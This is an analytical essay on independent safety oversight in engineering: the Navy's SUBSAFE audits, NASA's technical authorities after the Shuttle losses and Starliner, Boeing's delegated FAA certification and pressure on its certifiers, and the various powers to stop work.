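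The separation has limits because all three offices belong to the same command. The safety office and some of the engineers who hold warrants are in NAVSEA's Undersea Warfare Directorate. The deputy commander for undersea warfare certifies submarines after a major overhaul, and the executive in charge of the submarine building programmes certifies new ones. Both officials have an interest in getting submarines to sea, but neither can approve one without verifying that all the offices concur and resolving any dissent. In practice, the technical authority and the safety office each have something close to a veto.

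### From a weld record to sea trials

SUBSAFE certification covers a submarine's design, material, fabrication and testing. It depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which consists of signed records made during the work, such as weld forms and pressure-test results. If a welder repairs a seawater pipe perfectly but the yard loses the test record, the pipe cannot be certified until someone produces new evidence.

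The safety office runs two main types of audit. In a certification audit, the team examines one submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul, sampling its records and installed equipment. In a functional audit, the team examines an organisation's procedures and watches work in progress. Shipyards, contractors, engineering offices, the fleet and NAVSEA headquarters itself all undergo functional audits and must answer the findings. Shipyards and the fleet must also audit themselves.

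According to Leveson, a typical audit team has 20 to 30 members. About 80% come from SUBSAFE facilities around the country and the rest from headquarters. Most of the auditors therefore do similar work elsewhere and know what to look for. But an auditor's own facility may be audited next year, so he could be tempted to go easy. The audited facility helps the team get its facts right, and the team tells the facility about problems as they come up.

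A deficiency found in a certification audit is considered in deciding whether the submarine may sail. The yard can redo the work, or the warrant holder can accept the departure from the standard. The programme manager gathers the evidence against a checklist, and the technical authority and the safety office review and approve it before it goes to the certifying official. A second review follows the sea trials. Findings carry more weight in this process than in a US nuclear plant, where the managers of the audited area propose the date for a correction. An open finding can keep the submarine in port, which gives the programme manager his own reasons to settle it quickly.

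Functional audits have slightly less leverage, because they examine an organisation rather than a ship about to sail. However, NAVSEA must qualify and authorise every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, so a yard that fails badly risks losing that business.

### Sixteen losses, then one

From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. From SUBSAFE's creation to Sullivan's testimony in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have addressed. The Navy had never lost a certified submarine. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the programme "wildly successful".

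At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck alone does not plausibly explain the drop. But the old rate is a poor baseline because it includes the primitive boats of the First World War. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost only two other submarines, Cochino in 1949 after a battery fire and Stickleback in 1958 after a collision. Three losses in 18 years would suggest roughly seven in the next 40. The actual figure of one is still far lower, although neither Cochino nor Stickleback began to sink because of a burst pipe joint, as the Navy thinks Thresher did.

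Submarine design, training and operating rules also changed after 1963, and no comparable fleet carried on without SUBSAFE. Researchers therefore can't use the record to isolate SUBSAFE's effect, let alone the effect of separating the technical authority from the programme manager. But the Navy did build and run a large submarine fleet under rules that its programme managers could not waive.

The loss record is also slow to reveal problems. In the mid-1980s, when the Navy had gone more than 20 years without losing a certified submarine, audits and a senior review group found that success had made people complacent. They had begun to treat standards as goals and were lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration. The original structure evidently needed upkeep, and part of the Navy's response was to strengthen the checkers. In 1985 it set up the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance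 Office as an independent organisation within the directorate. One lesson it recorded was that safety and quality staff need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure.

### The steel tests at the Bradken foundry

SUBSAFE certification depends on accurate records. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008, cast high-yield steel for submarine hulls. The Navy required the steel to pass tests of strength and toughness so that it would not fail in situations such as a collision. For 30 years the foundry produced castings that had failed those tests, according to the Justice Department's *Former metallurgist lab director pleads guilty*. Elaine Thomas, its director of metallurgy, falsified the results for more than 240 productions of steel. The Daily Herald, in *Feds*, reported that these made up nearly half of the high-yield steel Bradken produced for Navy submarines.

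Thomas told investigators that she had passed some of the steel because she thought it was stupid to test it at −100°F. She was, in effect, granting her own waivers. An engineer can reasonably think a requirement is excessive, and a technical authority exists partly to hear that argument. But the Navy's experts could not weigh the risk of weaker steel because the paperwork listed it as having passed.

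Bradken's own controls did not catch Thomas either, prosecutors said in filings covered by The Hill's *Supplier delivered bad steel to Navy for subs, say court documents*. The company learned of the falsification in 2017, according to AP's *Feds*, and later paid $10.9 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. A judge sent Thomas to prison in February 2022. Prosecutors did not allege that any submarine part had failed, but the Navy had to spend more on maintenance to make sure the submarines stayed seaworthy.

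Investigators found the false results by comparing the foundry's internal records with the results Thomas had certified. An auditor with access to the laboratory's raw records could in principle have made the same comparison years earlier, but an auditor at the shipyard would have seen only a complete, signed certificate. The fraud began about 30 years before 2017, around the time the Navy was tightening SUBSAFE in response to complacency, and lasted through decades in which the Navy lost no certified submarine. Separate technical authority stops a manager from openly lowering the standard, but to catch someone who lowers it secretly, auditors need to test some of the material themselves or have another laboratory do it.

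### Challenger and Columbia

NASA came to the same idea after losing two Space Shuttles and 14 astronauts.

Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, found that earlier flights had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. Because of this damage, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had imposed a launch constraint in 1985, meaning that the Shuttle should not fly until the problem was dealt with. The same manager was responsible for both the project's progress and the constraint, and he waived the constraint for one flight after another, including Challenger's last.

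The Commission was also surprised that, in many hours of testimony, nobody mentioned NASA's safety staff. At the Marshall and Kennedy centres, safety offices worked under the organisations they were supposed to check. The Commission recommended a headquarters safety office, independent of the programmes, with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at the centres still relied on the programmes for much of their money.

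The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003 because insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and knocked a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's "organizational culture and structure" had as much to do with the loss as the physical causes did (cited in House Committee on Science, *NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges in the Wake of the Columbia Disaster*, 2003).

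The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the Shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which the Board could find pictures. The programme had gradually come to treat this as a maintenance problem. Managers were also working towards a fixed launch date of 19 February 2004 for an important section of the International Space Station, and NASA headquarters had distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters, but managers let the Shuttle keep flying while they looked into the cause. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

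The Board found that safety staff were in a weak position to object because they depended on the Shuttle programme for resources and could do little detailed analysis of their own. In a meeting they could either accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who had far more data. The Board thought cost and schedule could influence safety staff in these conditions without anyone intending it. The Shuttle's software checks had suffered from the same dependence in the early 1990s.

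### The authority NASA built

The Board studied SUBSAFE and the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and recommended a technical engineering authority for the Shuttle. The authority would be responsible for the technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, so that a manager could not reclassify a foam strike as routine, and would independently verify that a Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The Board separately recommended giving headquarters direct control of the Shuttle's safety staff, with independent funding.

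NASA's first version, introduced around the start of 2005, copied the Navy's warrants. In 2006 the agency switched to the arrangement it still broadly uses, with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. They work alongside projects but report through a separate chain that runs through the NASA centres to three chief officers at headquarters. A project that wants relief from a technical requirement must ask the requirement's owner. Where there is risk to people, the technical authorities must agree that the case is technically sound, the manager must accept the risk, and the people who will bear it, or someone speaking for them, must consent.

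NASA funds the technical authorities separately from the projects they oversee, through accounts that pay for the agency's general services. A project manager therefore can't retaliate against a chief engineer who raises objections by cutting that engineer's post. But projects still pay for much of the engineering and safety analysis the authorities rely on, so a manager's decisions can still affect how much the authorities know.

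If a NASA engineer thinks that a thruster will overheat and the project manager disagrees, the engineer can accept the decision, disagree but support it, or register a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of both chains of command, with notice to the level above that. If the two chains still disagree, the dispute moves up, as far as the NASA administrator if necessary. Meanwhile, the project manager may choose to proceed at risk, provided that the next level knows. This keeps one objection from stopping a project, but it can make the dissent harder to win, because the project keeps spending money on the disputed design.

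Before the Shuttle flight of July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recorded their objections to launching because foam might come off parts of the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He argued that waiting would create schedule pressure on later flights and that the crew could take refuge on the Space Station if the Shuttle was damaged. The two officials cited that refuge in deciding not to appeal, and the flight ended safely. Unlike before either Shuttle disaster, written objections had reached the administrator, but any NASA administrator is also responsible for the schedule.

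### The Starliner test flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule strained the arrangement in 2024. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the Space Station, and Starliner's first crewed flight was meant to last eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. The crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA spent the summer deciding whether they could safely return in Starliner, and in September it brought the capsule home empty. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

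The final decision went against both the schedule and Boeing's hopes for its capsule. It may have saved lives. According to investigators quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), another thruster failed during the empty return, and losing one more would have killed anyone aboard. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, the outside body that advises NASA and Congress on safety, initially commended the agency's handling of the mission (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*).

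A team that NASA chartered in February 2025 to investigate the flight was much more critical. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first of these, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem, and the investigators concluded that NASA had effectively mischaracterised its severity. As with the Shuttle's foam, NASA accepted the risk of departing from technical limits before anyone understood it, this time even though it needed the agreement of its technical authorities.

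NASA's "limited touch" approach to buying and managing the spacecraft, one of the root causes Aerospace America reports, may explain how that happened. It left the agency without the knowledge it needed to confidently certify a vehicle to carry people. The investigators also blamed poor systems engineering at Boeing and a culture in NASA's programme of accepting more risk in order to have two successful suppliers. A technical authority with the right to refuse a waiver can't use that right well if the contractor holds the data and the agency hasn't asked for enough of it.

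The 66 interviews show how hard it became to dissent during the flight. Some people felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Others thought managers in the programme and at Boeing presented data like lobbyists, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". People yelled in meetings. Technical teams complained that they lacked time to analyse the data, and people attended every meeting in case managers made the decision there. For 41 of the 60 months before the launch, the programme had been within six months of a planned launch date, so deadline pressure had become almost permanent.

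Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said in February 2026 that witnesses thought the programme's managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. He had flown twice in SpaceX capsules and took over after Starliner's flight, so he risked little by criticising how his predecessors managed a Boeing craft. But the investigators had finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, and NASA accepted it as final. Outsiders can't check much of the report's technical content, because NASA blacked out many details at Boeing's direction.

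The safety panel criticized NASA for not declaring the thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the flight. Susan Helms, who chairs the panel, explained in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that such a declaration brings in investigators from outside the teams involved. Charlie Precourt, another member, thought an early declaration would also have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. The Columbia board had wanted a separate authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, for much the same reason.

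In its report on 2025, the panel set out four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel worried that NASA might not be able to provide these, because experienced staff were leaving and fixed-price contracts had reduced NASA's view of what companies were doing. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that budget cuts were about to shrink the agency's workforce to its smallest size since 1960. In June 2026, Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that the next Starliner flight, without a crew, still had no date and could be up to a year away.

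### Delay and divided responsibility

A separate technical authority does slow work down, as critics say, at least when it refuses a waiver that a manager would have granted, and some of those refusals will turn out to have been unnecessary. The Navy limits the delay by applying SUBSAFE to only part of the submarine and by making clear in advance who decides. Blurred authority can also waste time, as it did on Starliner, where nobody knew which meeting mattered.

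Another worry is that project engineers will leave safety to the safety staff. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, supports this objection, because it does not hand safety to a separate office. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, its director, Admiral Skip Bowman, said at the same 2003 hearing as Sullivan that he was both head of the programme and its chief safety officer, and heard of all safety issues as they happened. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, he credited the programme's safety culture with 55 years of success.

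Naval Reactors is unusual, though. Its director serves for eight years, much longer than most managers stay on a project, so he will probably still be in office when a shortcut causes trouble. He also has deep technical knowledge and his own staff of engineers. Giving the same double role to a manager who has two years to deliver a spacecraft would put that manager in the same position as the booster manager before Challenger.

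SUBSAFE is designed to keep responsibility on the project, even though only people outside it can waive requirements. Programme managers remain accountable for meeting the requirements, and workers sign for their own work. Every year, people in the programme listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and their trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

The worry that project engineers become complacent also fits the two Shuttle accidents poorly. The night before Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against launching in the cold. Engineers working on Columbia asked for pictures of the wing. In both cases the engineers closest to the hardware were worried, but the managers above them had the power to carry on.

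## Aircraft company employees who certify on the regulator's behalf

In US aviation, some of the engineers closest to the hardware work for an aircraft manufacturer but act for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), when they decide whether a design or a finished aircraft meets the safety rules. This arrangement is called delegated certification. The engineers can block the company's approval by refusing to sign, a formal power that the worried engineers on Challenger and Columbia lacked.

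### The unit inside the company

Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s. Since 2005 the FAA has been able to delegate a wide range of work to a whole organisation through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company is the ODA holder, and the people in it who do the FAA's work form the ODA unit. Congress later required a panel of experts to review how Boeing ran its unit. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* explains that a unit member doing delegated work is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must give members enough authority to do this work and keep their other duties from interfering with it.

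Boeing received its first ODAs in 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 people. Engineers in the unit approve designs and witness tests, while other members inspect parts and aircraft on the production side. Their work feeds into three main kinds of certificate, which the travel blog View from the Wing, in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, distinguishes:

- A type certificate confirms that a design complies with the regulations.
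- A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft to that design.
- An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate.

The airworthiness certificate is a hold point at the end of production, because the aircraft can't go into service until someone issues it.

The FAA sets the standards, decides which functions to delegate, audits the unit and can take functions back. It also keeps the decision on whether to approve a new type of airliner. Boeing's unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, but the FAA certified the design in March 2017.

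The company nominates the unit's members, who may be its own employees, contractors or consultants, or employees of its suppliers. The FAA has had to approve each new member since 2022. Boeing also sets the pay of members on its own staff and decides whom to promote and whom to lay off in a bad year.

### Expertise, capacity and two jobs at once

Delegation gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, with historically fewer than 100 assigned to Boeing, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. Most Boeing engineers never certify anything, so the ODA unit is a fairer comparison. That unit, which includes inspectors as well as engineers, is more than twice the size of the FAA's whole certification engineering staff. The FAA could not take over all of the unit's work without hiring many people, probably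 from the companies it regulates.

Congress once required the FAA to delegate even more. Under a provision recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code, the agency had to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved procedures manual, with exceptions. Congress removed the provision in 2020.

Employees who certify aircraft for the FAA have a conflict of interest, because refusing to approve an aircraft delays a delivery their employer is counting on and may embarrass the colleagues who built it. Some must also do company work that bears directly on their work for the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that an employee named Kucera was responsible both for testing General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf and for preparing the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

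### Undue pressure at Boeing

Undue pressure here means an attempt by people at the company to influence a finding that a unit member makes for the FAA. Boeing surveyed its unit about such pressure in November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee included them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

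More than 520 members took part, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and confusion between their role for the FAA and their role as Boeing's technical experts.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. This is somewhat reassuring, but an engineer who knows how to report pressure can still be under it, or be afraid to report it.

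The survey recorded only what members perceived, and the committee's figures don't show how many of them gave in to pressure. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, were openly critical of both Boeing and the FAA. But the numbers came from Boeing, which had no reason to inflate them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. A flight-control program called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down when that sensor was wrong, played a central role in both crashes. The survey does not show that anyone pressured a unit member to approve MCAS, and much of the committee's criticism was about information Boeing had not shared clearly. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, almost two years after certifying the aircraft. Protecting unit members from pressure would have done little to help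 FAA staff who didn't understand how the system worked.

In a July 2020 letter, the leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2020) nevertheless maintained that problems with the ODA had contributed to the crashes. They noted that the FAA had notified Boeing, in June 2019 and March 2020, of two investigations into possible ODA violations, which Bloomberg had linked to undue pressure. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded more broadly that Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that ODA personnel were "adequately independent" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*).

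### The 2020 Act

Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its rules on unit members are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, which makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a member's delegated work. Interference can take either of two forms:

- "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think someone intended as improper influence on the member's work;
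- other duties or activities that conflict with the member's work for the FAA.

A supervisor who breaks the rule faces a civil penalty for each violation, and the FAA can still use its other powers against people and companies.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, summarises the law as a ban on exerting undue pressure and on giving members work unrelated to certification. The law's wording is narrower on both points. It clearly covers a manager who yells at an inspector to sign, but it may not cover one who remarks every morning that the customer's crew is waiting at the hotel, because those remarks aren't blatant. It also allows a member to have unrelated work that does not conflict with her findings.

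Members must promptly report interference to an office that the company designates. That office must investigate and send the FAA the reported instances, along with its results, any action the company took and any mitigating factors. The accused supervisor's employer therefore conducts the first investigation. This section of the law does not stop members from also reporting directly to the FAA.

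The Act also changed who appoints members. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA has 30 days to accept or reject each person a company nominates, and may not hand that decision back to the company. It must set minimum qualifications that cover technical skill, good character, knowledge of the rules and any recent record of serious enforcement action. A nominee may start work while the FAA decides, if the company allows it and the FAA is satisfied with the company's safeguards. If the FAA then rejects the nominee, it must review every decision that person has made. The FAA can also withdraw its approval of a member at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate.

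These powers are better suited to removing a weak member than to protecting a strict one. The FAA can reject an unqualified nominee or dismiss someone who signs too easily, but it can't make Boeing nominate its strictest engineer or give her a raise after she has delayed a delivery.

### What unit members told the expert panel

The same Act required the expert panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members, including people from NASA and the FAA, reviewed seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and carried out over 250 interviews.

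In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of the ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The panel thought the new structure reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking" (a furlough is a temporary layoff).

Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The procedures the panel read also described the old structure. Every year, as the FAA requires, Boeing audited how well its engineers performed their delegated work, and the company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in the audit. The panel warned that this could erode the engineer's independence and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing such supervisors from the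 audit.

Members gave examples of managers treating people differently, or changing their assignments when they had not requested it, after they raised concerns about interference. The panel also mentioned limited career growth as a possible consequence of deciding against the company. None of this involves a threat, and a manager could give an ordinary business reason for each step.

Employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, kept them anonymous, and they preferred to raise concerns with their managers. But a manager in an employee's reporting chain, with power over the employee's pay and discipline, could end up investigating that employee's report.

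Unit members and other engineers told the panel that the ban on interference made them hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. Good engineering needs such arguments, and if colleagues avoid them until the final documents are ready, the unit member will find problems later, when they cost more to fix and the pressure to overlook them is greater.

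Pressure also came from within the FAA. People at the agency said its managers had sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. A member who has risked her standing at work to refuse a finding might not do it again after being overruled.

The interviews can't show how common retaliation was. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand, which may have made them careful, while people with grievances may have been more eager to talk. The panel reported no percentage to compare with the 39% figure from 2016. It asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, but Boeing supplied none.

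The panel also reviewed Boeing's executive pay, in which product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. Executives who decide how much attention the unit gets therefore had little direct financial reason to put it ahead of deliveries, though some of their long-term pay depended on completing safety training.

### The door plug and the disputed 737

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts were missing. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 for two weeks and capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, a limit still in force in September 2025 (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*, 2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed lapses in Boeing's oversight of manufacturing and safety, combined with ineffective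 FAA inspections and audits (Michigan Public, 2025).

The door plug accident is stronger evidence about Boeing's production checks and the FAA's audits of them than about the independence of unit members. Boeing had not been allowed to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft since November 2019, so FAA inspectors were signing them instead. Those inspectors were independent of Boeing but did not catch the missing bolts, which suggests that the final sign-off is a poor place to look for mistakes made earlier in the factory.

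The FAA's investigation of the following months found evidence on independence. On 12 September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations from September 2023 to February 2024. They included hundreds of quality system violations at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing had also presented two unfit aircraft for airworthiness certificates.

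The agency further alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA was issuing the airworthiness certificates itself, so the member was presumably making some other finding that Boeing needed first. It is not clear from the announcement whether the member signed.

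This pressure occurred about three years or more after Congress banned interference, so the ban had not ended it. At the time, Boeing was under intense scrutiny and an expert panel was interviewing its staff. But the case did come to light, and the FAA treated the pressure as a violation even though it had not caused an accident.

The proposed fine was the largest the law allowed, but it was small for a company of Boeing's size. At 38 aircraft a month, it comes to about $14,000 per aircraft over six months, and these aircraft sell for tens of millions of dollars. The production cap probably hurt Boeing far more. Boeing had 30 days to respond after receiving the FAA's letters. It said in a statement that it regretted the accident and was working on its safety culture. It is unclear whether Boeing has since paid, contested or settled the fine.

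### Boeing's authority in 2026

The FAA withdrew some functions from Boeing's ODA but never cancelled it, and in May 2025 it renewed the authorisation for three years. The main change for new aircraft has been in who issues the airworthiness certificates.

| Period | 737 MAX | 787 |
|---|---|---|
| To November 2019 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |
| November 2019 to February 2022 | FAA | Boeing's unit |
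| February 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 to 19 July 2026 | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks |
| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing's unit | Boeing's unit |

FAA officials had tried to return this authority earlier, in August 2023, a few months before the door plug blew out. They had no objective criteria for doing so, according to View from the Wing's account of the inspector general's findings. Problems found in 737 inspections were increasing at the time, and the case for returning the authority for the 787 was based on three inspections.

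The FAA used a better method the second time, announcing on 26 September 2025 that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Both were certifying aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a marked difference in their results would have been hard to attribute to the aircraft. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own, and returned to Boeing the authority to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

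That is reasonable evidence that Boeing's unit members were not approving aircraft without proper checks. However, the announcement gave no numbers, and everyone at Boeing had good reason to leave the members alone, because they knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that the company could lose its authority over lenient findings. A harder test of the unit's independence will come when the comparison is over and deliveries are late. *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that the restored authority matters for Boeing's plans to build and deliver more aircraft. The demands on the unit are therefore likely to grow.

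The FAA will keep inspecting critical assembly work and auditing the production system. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, argued that letting company employees issue the final certificates again would give inspectors more time to find risks earlier in manufacturing. The missing door-plug bolts are evidence for his argument, provided the inspectors do move to the factory floor.

The FAA has accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and is tracking the company's progress on them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel recommended only evaluating company supervisors' part in the annual audit, so Boeing and the FAA could carry out that recommendation in full and still leave those supervisors in place.

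### The European monitor

European Union rules require approved companies that design or build aircraft to have an independent monitoring function, whose staff check that the company follows the rules and that its procedures are adequate. These staff have direct access to the accountable manager, the senior executive who answers to the regulator for the company's compliance and can commit money to it.

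A European monitor has a role similar to that of the head of QA at a nuclear plant. She audits the system for the company, whereas an American unit member decides on a particular design or aircraft for the government. The unit member has more immediate power because he can refuse to sign. The monitor is better placed to notice a pattern, such as engineers in one department always approving documents on the last afternoon before a deadline, and to report it to someone who can hire more engineers or move the deadline.

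Direct access has the same weakness here as at Davis-Besse. A middle manager can't easily suppress a monitor's complaint, but the monitor has little protection from a chief executive who wants the aircraft delivered.

### Pay and promotion under the ban

A ban on interference can deter the crudest pressure, because a unit member can cite it when a supervisor shouts at her, and the supervisor risks his own money by breaking it. But subtler pressure costs the company little and is hard to prove. Suppose a unit member earns $150,000 a year, and after she refuses to sign for an aircraft, her raise is two percentage points smaller than it would have been. She loses $3,000 a year, or $45,000 over the next 15 years. Her manager can say that a colleague had a better year, and he may believe that this was the reason.

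Seeing a colleague get a disappointing raise after a refusal is enough to affect her judgement, even if it never happens to her. The law's definition of interference probably doesn't cover such a raise, which isn't blatant and usually doesn't come with a statement that a reasonable person would call improper. General whistleblower protections may help her, but she would still have to show that the raise was connected to the refusal.

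The second half of the definition, on conflicting duties, looks more useful. An FAA auditor can see from job descriptions and work assignments that someone is testing engines he is also responsible for getting through the test, without having to work out what his manager was thinking. But strictly separating these duties would need more people, and the panel found that experienced members were leaving and Boeing was struggling to replace them.

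Moving decisions about pay to managers inside the ODA organisation would also help, as long as those managers make the decisions in practice and not just on the organisation chart. They would still work for Boeing, but they would not have a delivery date to meet. Having the FAA employ the members would make them most independent of the company. However, it would be expensive, the agency would lose some of their inside knowledge, and they would still be exposed to FAA managers who make deals with the company.

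In a unit of more than 1,000 people, a cheaper check would be for the FAA to require annual figures comparing the raises, promotions, transfers and layoffs of members who had recently refused a finding with those of similar members who had not. One poor raise would not prove retaliation, but if 50 members who refused findings got smaller raises on average than their colleagues, Boeing would have to explain why. Companies could still avoid refusals by nominating agreeable people, but the figures would at least test for the type of retaliation that members described to the panel, which investigating one complaint at a time is likely to miss.

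## The authority to stop work

An engineer in Boeing's ODA unit can block an approval by refusing to sign, but this does not stop the assembly line. The factory can keep building aircraft to the design she doubts, which makes it more expensive to act on her objection later. Stopping the work requires a different power. People use "stop-work authority" loosely for several powers, which differ in who can overrule a stop and who decides when work restarts.

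### Five powers

| Power | Typical holder | Who can overrule it | Who may restart work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a halt | a safety committee, a consultant or any worker | the manager who receives the advice | nothing has stopped |
| Refusing a signature | a member of an aviation company's ODA unit | the regulator she acts for | an authorised signatory, by signing |
| Holding work at a hold point | an inspector or regulator named in advance | whoever may waive the hold point | the named party, by releasing it |
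| Stopping a job | nuclear QA staff, or anyone on an offshore rig | a senior manager | offshore, the person in overall charge of the facility |
| Shutting a facility | a regulator, or control-room staff in an emergency | for a regulator's order, a hearing board or court | the regulator, if it gave the order |

Work stops at a hold point until an inspector approves it, so she doesn't have to interrupt anyone. This takes less nerve than stopping a job that would otherwise continue, but planners have to know in advance where problems are likely. The power to stop a job lets her act on problems they did not expect.

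### Stopping work at a nuclear plant

An older section of the NRC's Standard Review Plan, on design and construction, adds a power to stop work that is not in Appendix B. Under that section, the company should designate QA staff who are sufficiently free from cost and schedule pressure, and give them written responsibility for stopping unsatisfactory work and controlling whether defective material is processed further, delivered or installed. The Nuclear Energy Institute's model programme also gives inspectors the power to stop work, and extends it to suppliers' off-site work.

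Suppose a QA inspector finds welders using the wrong metal on a cooling pipe. She can stop the welding, but that doesn't shut down a reactor running next door. The company's procedures determine who restarts the job, usually after QA has verified the correction. If the construction manager thinks she is wrong, the dispute goes to an executive responsible for both of them, as disputes over audit findings do.

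Hold points are harder to bypass unnoticed. Under NQA-1, the nuclear industry's quality assurance standard, anyone who waives one must record the consent before work continues. In Britain, the nuclear regulator can also specify stages of construction and commissioning that an operator may not begin without the regulator's consent.

Licensed control-room operators may shut a reactor down if they judge that it is in danger. The NRC can also order a shutdown, as it did on 31 March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. According to the order, control-room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive on duty for at least five months, and shift supervisors knew or should have known. The order took effect immediately. A company may ask for a hearing and challenge the immediate effect, but must obey in the meantime. Peach Bottom's owner needed the NRC's agreement to restart, and no reactor there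 ran again until 1989.

### Offshore rules after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people, and the well spilled oil for months. The crew had the authority to stop work, but the presidential commission on the spill reported that in a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members questioned thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

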